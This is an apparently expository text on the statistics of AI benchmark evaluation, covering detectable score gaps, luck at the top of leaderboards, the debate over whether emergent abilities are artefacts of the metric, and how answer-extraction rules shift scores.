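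Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the abilities of the models and the difficulties of the items together. A basic version is

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the item

where p is the probability of a correct answer, and the difficulties are random draws from a normal curve. The estimated spread of that curve indicates how much the choice of items matters. On data from 22 models and three benchmarks, the method gave accuracies similar to those from simple averaging. In the comparison that NIST published for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its intervals for generalized accuracy were also narrower. The extra precision depends on assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty curve, which evaluators have to check.

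The mixed models also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the AI models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions the models would miss. Models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, another benchmark, but the average hides a difference in how the results varied. On the task that asks about small tables of data, results were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question but varied a lot between questions. On the task that asks whether arguments are logically valid, results varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same one. An evaluator who can afford more testing would therefore gain more from adding questions to the first task than to the second.

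### The smallest detectable difference

An evaluator can work out before a test how large a gap it is likely to detect. Let d be the share of items on which two models disagree. The item-by-item difference is +1 or −1 on that share and 0 elsewhere, so its variance is d minus the square of the gap, which is close to d when the gap is small. The standard error of the gap is then about √(d/N). To be significant at the 5% level, an observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that size, the observed gap would exceed the threshold only half the time. Raising the chance to 80% requires a true gap 0.84 standard errors larger, so

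smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.80 √(d/N)

Here is what the formula gives, in percentage points:

| Items | Models disagree on 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The number of items needed depends on the pair of models as well as the test. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses this formula to audit methods for answering questions about long videos. On the same number of items, a gain of 3.0 points from one kind of system change was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points from another, because the first kind altered few answers and the second altered many.

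*Music I Care About* (2026), a test of how well models perceive music, resampled its own results to estimate the smallest gap between models it could detect with different numbers of questions. The gap was 30 points with 15 questions, 6 points with 300 and 2 points with 1,500. These figures are optimistic for a single test, because each comparison pooled ten random subsets of the stated size.

In *PolyRoute*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) calculated the smallest difference their own leaderboard can detect. Their benchmark has 322 customer-support messages in 12 languages, and systems must send each message to one of three departments. The top five fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of the messages on average. At a stricter 1% significance level, the multiplier rises from 2.80 to 3.42, and the smallest detectable difference is 3.42 × √(0.036/322), or 3.6 points. The largest gap among the five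 is 2.8 points, which is below even the 3.0-point limit at the 5% level, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank them. The formula is only approximate with so few disagreements, but an exact sign test also requires a lopsided result. Two of these systems would differ on about 12 messages, and at least 11 of those would have to favour the same system to reach the 1% level. A single language has only about 26 messages, so even systems that disagree on a quarter of them would need a gap of 34 points.

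Solving the formula for the number of items gives how many are needed to detect a chosen gap. For the models that scored 24 and 21 out of 30, detecting a true 10-point gap would take about 123 shared items if they disagreed at the same rate, or about 290 items each on separate tests. Kotawala shows that a common shortcut for adapting standard sample-size tools to paired data gives about half the correct number when scores are close, in one example 515 items instead of 1,028.

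Large benchmarks can also have too few questions to reliably detect the gaps they show between models. Kotawala examined the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. For four pairs, the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size 80% of the time. Treating the 14 subjects as clusters raised that number to six. On HellaSwag, two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 items. One version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054, so whether the gap counted as significant depended on the version used. Detecting such a gap reliably would take about twice as many items.

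Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two models are equal. A developer who compresses a model to make it cheaper may want to show that nothing important has been lost. This requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole plausible range of gaps lies within a chosen margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) estimates that showing equivalence within 2 points takes 2,164 items on MMLU and 749 on GPQA, assuming the true difference is zero. GPQA is harder but needs fewer items because compression changes fewer of the results.

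### Luck at the top of a leaderboard

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high, because the model in first place is partly there through luck. Suppose ten models are tested on 500 tasks, and each would solve 78% of all similar tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the errors in the ten scores were independent, the highest score would be about 2.9 points too high on average. The inflation is smaller in practice because the models are tested on the same tasks, and an unusually easy or hard set tends to raise or lower all their scores together.

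*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this selection effect on 14 benchmarks. The method repeatedly ranks the models on a random subset of a benchmark's tasks and records how far the winner's score on the subset exceeds that model's score on the full benchmark. It then scales the average excess to the size of the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-engineering tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. The correction lowered both to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction.

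The researchers checked the method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The top-ranked model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the correction reduced the average inflation in the top-ranked model's score from 1.41 points to 0.21. Across the 14 benchmarks, corrections to the top-ranked model's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. The corrections account only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for variation between runs or any training on the test questions.

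The same resampling gives a rank interval, the range of places a model could hold given the uncertainty in the scores. Both leaders on SWE-bench Verified had 80% intervals from first to sixth place, and Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the top tier. That number depends on another cutoff, the interval level, and rises to 24 with 95% intervals.

Another way to build a rank interval is to test every pair of models. If two of ten models are significantly better than a given model and five are significantly worse, its place is between third and fifth. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found in simulations that when some models were exactly tied, intervals of this kind contained the true rank about 98% of the time, compared with only 66% for intervals from an ordinary bootstrap. Xu and colleagues draw smaller samples to avoid this problem with the bootstrap, but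 their intervals describe how ranks vary across the samples and are not guaranteed to contain the true rank a given percentage of the time.

Rank uncertainty is just as large on leaderboards for AI systems that forecast time series, such as electricity demand. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) computed the smallest detectable difference for six of these leaderboards. One, GIFT-Eval, orders 128 entries by their average rank over 97 test configurations. Those configurations come from only 28 datasets, and results from the same dataset tend to rise and fall together, so they counted 28 independent sources of evidence. The smallest detectable difference is then 6.8 places in average rank, while neighbours in the top ten are typically 0.91 places apart. Detecting a gap that small would take about 48 times as many datasets.

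On four other leaderboards, the smallest detectable difference was between 3.6 and 19 times the typical gap. The exception was BOOM, which could separate all nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten if each of its 2,554 series counted as independent, but only five pairs when the researchers grouped the series into 23 domains. Small gaps also made the rankings less stable. When a leaderboard ranks entries against one another on each task, a new submission can change the average ranks of the others. On the four leaderboards with a usable history, new submissions reversed the order of 43 pairs of top-ten entries whose own results had not changed.

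Many leaderboard gaps survive careful testing. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 160 bookkeeping tasks and compared all 36 pairs. If the nine were equally good, 36 tests at the 5% level would produce 1.8 false differences on average. The researchers therefore used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. With this correction, 34 of the 36 gaps remained significant, and the other two were between models next to each other in the ranking.

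The benchmark could do this with 160 tasks partly because the models were far apart, with scores from 24.4% to 56.4%. Its scoring also helped, because it recorded much more about each task than a single pass or fail. Each task had about 14 criteria, and a model's score was the share it met, averaged over three runs. When Benchek and colleagues instead required a fully correct result in all eight attempts at a task, the best model scored 2.6%, so no two of the nine models could differ by more than about four tasks.

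## Re-scoring stored answers with a different metric

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow, with a bigger model scoring far higher than a smaller one from the same family. Researchers disagree about how much these gains depend on using all-or-nothing scoring instead of partial credit. When critics re-scored the models' existing answers with a different metric, some of the sudden gains became gradual, which suggested that the original metric had produced them.

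### The claim about emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it can't be predicted by extending the trend from the smaller ones. Many of their examples came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. One task is to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until they had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until they had 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did well above chance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites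 a list of 137 such abilities.

The claim mattered for safety as well as forecasting. If abilities appear without warning, developers can learn little about what dangerous things a larger model could do by testing a smaller one.

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the metric caused the jumps in score. On six BIG-bench tasks, they compared the usual scores with the loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct text a higher probability. Larger models had lower loss even when their scores stayed near zero or chance. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, and three tasks with written answers showed jumps under every metric BIG-bench offered for them, including some that give partial credit.

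### How a smooth loss can produce a sharp jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric had probably created the published jumps. They start from a regularity that researchers have observed in many kinds of neural network: the average loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration, they assume that a model with N parameters has a loss of

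loss = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so the probability of a correct token is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

If errors are independent, exact match on an answer of L tokens succeeds with probability p^L, as for any answer with several parts. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but the resulting curves resemble the published ones. Here is an example for a five-token answer, with c set to one billion and α to −0.5:

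| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance of a correct token | Average wrong tokens out of 5 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.16 | 4% | 4.8 | 0.00001% |
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 37% | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 1.4 | 21% |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 trillion | 0.03 | 97% | 0.2 | 85% |

The loss falls by the same factor in every row, and the number of wrong tokens declines steadily. Exact match stays below 1% for the first two models, then climbs 20 points and then another 40. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the ability appears between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters.

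Schaeffer and colleagues give two main causes for such false jumps. The more important is that the metric distorts steady progress by giving near-zero scores to models with low token accuracy. The other is that tests have too few items to measure small success rates. The 1-billion-parameter model in the table succeeds 0.7% of the time, so it would have about a 50% chance of getting every item wrong on a 100-item test. On a 1,000-item test, it would get about seven right and would no longer seem wholly unable to do the task.

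Adding test items would not make the rise from 1% to 21% to 61% less steep, because those are the true exact-match rates. Extra items would also be useless for the smallest model, which would get only about one in seven million right. Only a different metric could show that model's progress. Schaeffer and colleagues add that developers train few very large models, which leaves wide gaps between the points on a graph.

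Multiple-choice scoring has a cutoff too. BIG-bench's multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so a tiny change in the probabilities can turn a 0 into a 1. Alpay and Alakkad proved a general version of this in 2026. If a quantity rises towards 1 as models grow, and the score is 0 below a cutoff and 1 from the cutoff upwards, the score jumps when the quantity reaches the cutoff, however small the steps in the quantity are. In their example, the quantity is 1 − 1/λ for a model of size λ, and the cutoff is 0.9. Between sizes 9 and 10, the quantity rises from 0.889 to 0.900 and the score goes from 0 to 1.

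A jump in a thresholded score therefore does not imply a jump in the underlying quantity. The theorem does not show whether the quantity was smooth in any real case. It also covers only one quantity and one cutoff, whereas a benchmark averages many items. If 100 items crossed their cutoffs at 100 different model sizes, the average would rise one point at a time. The average can jump only if many items cross at about the same size, and the cutoff alone doesn't explain why they would.

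Alpay and Alakkad report a smooth rise in partial credit in their own test of language models, which is weak evidence on that point. On the six items where exact match jumped, the eight weaker models each earned partial credit equivalent to at most one item, while the ninth earned the equivalent of six, so the jump also appears under partial credit.

### Token edit distance and the Brier score

To re-score written answers, Schaeffer and colleagues used token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the reference answer. Suppose the question is 47 × 86, the reference answer is 4042, and each digit is one token. The answers 4032, with one wrong digit, and 442, with one missing digit, both have a distance of 1, while 3931 has a distance of 4. Exact match gives all three a score of 0. The distance ignores the size of the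 numerical error, so 9042, which is 5,000 too high, has a smaller distance than 3931, which is only 111 too low.

The Brier score is for questions with options, and it uses the probabilities the model gives them. For one question with C options, it is

(y₁ − q₁)² + (y₂ − q₂)² + … + (y_C − q_C)²

where q is the model's probability for an option, and y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The benchmark score is the average over questions. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible is 2.

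Suppose a model gives 0.34 to the correct option, 0.36 to a wrong one, and 0.15 to each of the other two. Its Brier score on that question is 0.66² + 0.36² + 0.15² + 0.15², or 0.61. If a slightly larger model gives 0.36 to the correct option and 0.34 to the same wrong one, its score is 0.57. The multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score improves by only 0.04.

### Re-scored arithmetic, BIG-bench and artificial jumps

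Schaeffer and colleagues had four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. As model size increased, performance under exact match jumped when the answer had four or five digits, but it improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by token edit distance. When they generated more test items, every model, even the smallest, had an exact-match score above chance. As predicted, exact match fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, while token edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

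This is the paper's strongest evidence, because the two curves differ only in the metric. But each curve has only four points, one per model. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and there are no data for sizes in between.

Most other model families' stored outputs were not public, so Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed the published BIG-bench results. They used BIG-bench's own measure of suddenness, which divides the range of scores in a model family by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes (the square root of the median squared step). Scores of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 give 40/10, or 4, while scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 give 39/1, or 39. By this measure, at most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Four did on a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. Two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact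 match, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases.

How strongly that figure counts against the two metrics depends on how common they are. If they also accounted for 92% of all BIG-bench results, it would be no evidence against them. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench often scores a task by several metrics, which makes the absence of jumps under the others stronger evidence. They also warn that some jumps may be due to chance, since BIG-bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000.

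BIG-bench published LaMDA's outputs, so Schaeffer and colleagues could re-score them. They chose tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

The researchers also created jumps on purpose in networks that process images, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that read handwritten characters showed a similar jump when a group of images counted as correct only if the network labelled every image in it correctly.

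These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump in networks that improve smoothly. Because the researchers chose the metrics to have that effect, the experiments can't show how often metrics have produced such jumps by accident. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities, and they limit their conclusion to the cases already published.

### When only the exact answer is useful

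Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that exact match often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and would do little to test whether a model can add. The arithmetic example above supports this, since token edit distance scores 9042 higher than 3931 for no reason a person doing sums would recognize.

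The two sides disagree partly because one measures how often a user gets a correct answer and the other measures how close a model has come to giving one. In the table above, exact match rises from almost nothing to 21% between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, while loss falls smoothly. Both changes are real, but it is wrong to infer from the near-zero exact match that the smaller model had made no progress.

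Wei also argued that a smooth substitute metric would be important if it let people predict the jump, but had seen no substantial evidence that any did. In the 2022 data, the loss had improved steadily among small models, but that trend didn't show the size at which their scores would start to rise sharply.

Some jumps also remained when the metric changed. On a task that asks models to convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss curve itself bent sharply, and scores on partial-credit metrics rose suddenly at the same model size as scores on all-or-nothing metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues partly explain this by showing that partial credit does not guarantee a smooth score. In their simulation, ROUGE-L-Sum, which looks for sequences of words that an answer shares with one or more references, dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. This cannot explain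 the bend in the loss curve.

Wei's post also shows tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it suddenly improves. If errors are independent, exact-match scoring can't turn steady progress into a decline, so either the larger models in that range really were worse at those tasks or the dip was due to chance.

### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models on the same body of text and tested them, including versions saved partway through training, on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, performance improved from the beginning. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese examination benchmark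 C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On these, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues then re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The threshold remained under both metrics. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but it got no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 0.25.

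A model's Brier score can therefore improve even when the model gets no better at answering the questions. Du and colleagues compare two models that have learned nothing about which answers are correct. One always gives option A a probability of 1, so it scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. The other always spreads its probability evenly and scores 0.75. A family of models that moved from the first behaviour to the second would show smooth progress under the Brier score. A cutoff can create an apparent threshold, but a continuous metric can also hide a real one this way.

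Du and colleagues suspect that this happened when Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored LaMDA. Some of the published Brier scores were so low that Du and colleagues think Schaeffer's team divided each score by the number of options. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on two of the four tasks shown, 0.1875 on the third and 0.16 on the fourth, and only the largest LaMDA model beat those values. The new metric would then have smoothed the curves without showing that the smaller models had any of the ability.

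The loss on correct answers can mislead in the same way. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options moved together as models grew, and separated only at the size where performance increased substantially. Below that size, the change in loss did not reflect a growing ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

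A threshold in loss also implies a threshold in size. If models of different sizes train on the same number of tokens, their loss follows

loss = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are positive constants. Setting the loss equal to a threshold η gives the size at which the ability should appear:

N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The results of Du and colleagues support only part of the original claim. Small models' scores did not predict the later improvement, but scores rose gradually once the loss had passed the threshold. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens. They re-scored only the two multiple-choice benchmarks, so the thresholds on the mathematics problems still depend on exact-match scoring.

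### Training runs that split into two groups

Developers usually train one model of each size, so a graph of performance against size also reflects luck in training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured that luck by training 200 small models of each size on addition. Models of the same size differed only in the seed, which set their starting weights and the order of the training data. All the models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

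At many sizes, the 200 models fell into two groups, one with high accuracy on the longer sums and one with low accuracy. As size increased, the share of models in the high-accuracy group mostly grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from low to high accuracy. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore see either a steady rise or a jump, depending on the random seeds.

To check whether exact match had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues designed a continuous error score. Under exact match, the token that the model finds hardest decides the result. Their score takes the loss on each token of the correct answer, given the correct tokens before it, and keeps only the largest. It then averages these largest losses over the n items:

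error = (1/n) × (sum of the largest token loss in each item)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a correct answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 1.20, and the item's error is the largest of these, 1.20. If the last probability rises to 0.31, the error falls to 1.17. A tiny change in probability never makes the score jump. If an item's error is below 0.69, every correct token has a probability above one half, so a model that always writes the most probable token will get the whole answer right.

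The models still formed two groups under this score. Because the score is continuous, the gap between the groups means that few models had token probabilities in between. The split therefore came from the models themselves, not from rounding or a cutoff.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with 500 million parameters. They reset part of its upper layers to random values 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. The distribution of MMLU loss across copies also had more than one peak (p < 0.001). The distribution of loss on the training text had only one, so different seeds do not split every measurement. Copies of a version with 1.5 billion parameters formed a single group at or above chance. The copies near 0% had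 failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split mostly reflects whether a copy had learned that format.

In a third experiment, models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. Most of the six-layer models followed the correct rule on every test sentence, but some always followed the wrong one and scored 0%.

These results complicate comparisons between a small model and a large one. If the two belong to different groups, they really differ in ability, and changing the metric should not remove the gap. But the gap may be due to the random seed rather than model size, and a second small model trained the same way with another seed might have matched the large one. The experiments used small or partly reset models because training hundreds of large ones would cost too much, so nobody knows how often leading models split in this way.

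### Predicting task scores from loss

Wei's challenge was to use smaller models to predict a jump in a larger model's score, and the invented table makes this look easy. The two smallest models have losses of 3.16 and 1.00. Extending that trend gives a loss of 0.32 at 10 billion parameters, which implies an exact-match score of 21%. That score would be hard to predict from the small models' exact-match scores of 0.00001% and 0.7%.

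Forecasters have tried the same two steps on real models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes methods that first predict the loss from the computation used in training and then predict the task score from the loss. The second prediction is harder because, as Du and colleagues explain, the training loss is an average over every kind of document, while a task score depends on the loss for particular answers to particular questions. On a multiple-choice test, the score also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options.

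Forecasts of task scores are still unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite an earlier study by Lourie and others in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. They add that choosing the metric carefully reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also describes reliable prediction as an unsolved problem, even for methods that use the probability of the correct answer. Training after the main run also makes forecasting harder because it can change task scores a great deal without any change in the computation used for that run.

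One pattern that has held up better, reported by Lourie and colleagues, is that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, design or how they divide text into tokens. Loss can therefore help to compare such models even when nobody can predict which abilities a given loss will bring. It is much less useful for comparing products from different companies, which train on different data.

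Another approach is to make the jump appear at a smaller model size. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work in which researchers give smaller models extra training on a task and then fit a formula to the resulting shift. Given Zhao and colleagues' results, any such forecast has to estimate both how likely a training run is to succeed and how well a successful run will perform.

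### Which jumps the metric explains

The choice of metric best explains jumps on tasks with long exact answers, such as arithmetic with GPT-3. On arithmetic, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly under another metric, and models that had seemed to have no ability gave some correct answers on larger tests. The choice of metric does not explain the bend in the loss on the phonetic task, the thresholds that Du and colleagues found on MMLU and C-Eval, or the split between training runs.

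Most of the claimed cases in BIG-bench fall between these. Schaeffer and colleagues note that jumps appear most often under the multiple-choice grade, where errors can't build up over a long answer. For those tasks, their main evidence is the re-scoring of LaMDA, and Du and colleagues argue that most of the improvement it revealed was among models still doing no better than guessing. The 92% is therefore the share of claimed jumps that appeared under a metric capable of producing one, and the share actually caused by the metric could be much smaller. Finding that share would require the stored probabilities for every option, which developers have not released for many of the models.

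## Re-scoring stored answers with a different extraction rule

Before a metric can compare a free-text reply with a reference, a program has to find the answer in the reply, and the rule it uses can change a score as much as the metric can. Verma isolated this step by applying three extraction rules to the same saved replies from Qwen3-8B to the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

| Rule | What it extracts | Correct answers | Score |
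|---|---|---|---|
| Last number | The last number anywhere in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Marker | The number directly after four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Phrases | The number after "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, or else the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

All three rules can disagree on the same reply, as an invented example shows. A problem asks how many pencils Tom has left if he buys three boxes of eight and gives away six. The model writes "3 × 8 = 24" on one line, "Taking away 6 leaves 18" on the next, and "#### Pencils left: 18" on the last. The last-number rule returns 18, which is correct. The marker rule returns nothing because the hash signs are followed by a word. The phrase rule returns 24 if it accepts a number after an equals sign at the end of any line.

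The last-number rule isn't always the best. If the model had marked its answer properly and then added "Check: 18 and 6 make 24", the last-number rule would have wrongly taken 24 as the answer, while the marker rule would have found the right one. The 33 extra correct answers in the table are therefore a net figure. The phrase rule did badly because its patterns sometimes matched an intermediate step.

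Two laboratories could test this model, get identical replies and publish scores 35.8 points apart. Knowing the name of a rule may not be enough to reproduce a score. Elsewhere in the same book, Verma gives "strict" scores of 92.04% and 91.96% for this model on the same problems with the same length limit. Both are higher than the score under any of the three rules here.

### Re-marking the Open LLM Leaderboard

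A leaderboard applies the same extraction rule to every model, so the rule creates a false gap only if it misses more correct answers from some models than from others. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a case that affected thousands of models. The company hosts AI models for download, and its Open LLM Leaderboard ranked them on several tests. One of these, MATH-Hard, had 1,324 difficult high-school and university-level math problems.

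Each model saw five solved examples and had to end its own solution with the same set sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The old evaluator extracted the answer from that sentence, converted it into a symbolic expression with a program called SymPy, and compared the expression with the reference. Correct answers were lost at all three steps:

| Step | Model's text | Old evaluator | Math-Verify |
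|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's 1/9" | Nothing found | 1/9 |
| Extraction | A sentence with 5 in a box | Nothing found | 5 |
| Conversion | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 | The whole equation |
| Conversion | 100% | Nothing found | 1 |
| Comparison | 0.333333, with reference 1/3 | Different | Equal |
| Comparison | k = 1, with reference 1 | Different | Equal |
| Comparison | {1} ∪ {1, 4}, with reference {1, 4} | Different | Equal |

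Math-Verify, the company's replacement for the old evaluator, allows for rounding, which is why it accepts 0.333333 for 1/3.

In February 2025, Hugging Face announced that it had re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted. On average, a model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points, but scores for the Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for the DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put the answer in a box, where the old evaluator could not find it. Algebra scores rose most, by 8.27 points on average, probably because many algebra problems have several solutions, so the answer is a set. Some models gained nearly 90 points on an algebra subset.

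The change reshuffled the top 20 on MATH-Hard. Nvidia's AceMath models took the highest places, and almost all the models directly below them were Qwen derivatives. The top four in the overall ranking, which also counted the other tests, stayed the same. Further down, many models rose by 200 places or more.

The boxed answers are good evidence that the old scores were too low, because they show which correct answers the evaluator missed and why. The post doesn't report checking Math-Verify against hand-marked answers, so it can't show how many wrong answers the new program accepts. In one of its examples, the model's reply has 41 in a box but the table gives Math-Verify's reading as 4, which is either a misprint or a mistake by the program.

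Similar problems had affected the leaderboard in 2023. Its MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA models were far below those Meta had published, because the programs used to run MMLU built the prompts and extracted the model's choice differently. Later that year, the leaderboard's team added DROP, a reading test with many numerical answers, and removed it within weeks. The scoring program did not recognize a correct number if a line break followed it. The test also ended replies at the first full stop, which cut decimals short.

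### Which models lose the most

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured these losses for 36 models on 15 tests. The researchers told each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. A conventional program then extracted and compared the answers, and the researchers checked its marks against labels from a large language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5. Eleven people also labelled a random sample of the replies and agreed with Nemotron's labels 97.5% of the time on average.

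On mathematics problems with free answers, the program failed to extract an answer from more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's replies and about 20% of Qwen-3 32B's. Larger models usually followed the format better, but in mathematics the largest Llama followed it much less well than the smaller ones. Failed extraction lowered Llama-3 70B's score by 29.0 points, so fewer than half of its unreadable answers were right.

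The table separates points that models lost in extraction from points lost when the program compared an extracted answer with the reference. The last column shows how much the conventional marks changed the model's rank among the 36, averaged over the tests of that type.

| Model | Type of test | Lost in extraction | Lost in comparison | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Free-answer mathematics | 0.8 | 4.6 | Up 4.2 |
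| Llama-3 70B | Free-answer mathematics | 29.0 | 1.4 | Down 13.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Multiple choice | 0.2 | Gained 0.5 | Up 6.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 | Down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Answers from a passage | 0.0 | 30.8 | Down 1.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | Answers from a passage | 0.1 | 18.3 | Up 6.5 |

In mathematics, the scoring program reduced the gap between the large Llama and the small one by 25 points. On the passage tests, Gemma-3 4B lost more than 25 points but hardly moved in the ranking, because its competitors also lost heavily. Llama-3 70B lost 18 points on those tests and even rose in the ranking. A small scoring error that affects only a few models can therefore change the ranking more than a large one that affects most of them.

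Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used Math-Verify to compare mathematics answers, and some models still lost about 10 points after the program had found their answers. On one set of competition-style problems, the conventional marks agreed with the labels an average of only 73.3% of the time across the models. Math-Verify fixed the faults that Hugging Face listed, but a program that relies on a set format can still miss many correct answers.

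A very simple task can produce the same kind of false gap. In *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether each of 100 short texts was positive or negative. When the whole reply had to match the label, apart from minor differences in form, Llama-3.1-8B scored 93%, Qwen2.5-14B 90% and Llama-2-13B 58%. When the researchers extracted the label from the same replies before comparing it, Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 93%, but Qwen2.5-14B rose to 96%, taking the lead, and Llama-2-13B rose to 91%.

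Most of Llama-2-13B's apparent deficit came from how it phrased the label. The new order of the top two models is much less certain, because only three texts separate them. Arora and colleagues found no significant differences among the extracted scores, but they couldn't run the more sensitive paired test because they hadn't kept the results for each text.

### Near-zero scores with different causes

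A score close to zero can mean that the extraction rule missed the answers or that the model never wrote any. Berriche and colleagues found both among their cybersecurity benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | First score | What went wrong | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Merged, RedSage-Bench | 0.3% | Exact match demanded that the whole reply equal the reference | 80.0%, same replies |
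| Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | 0.0% | Generation stopped at the first line break, before the answer | 85.9%, new replies |
| GPT-5.4, SecEval | 0.3% | The length limit was too low for the hosting service, which rejected every request | 81.4%, new replies |

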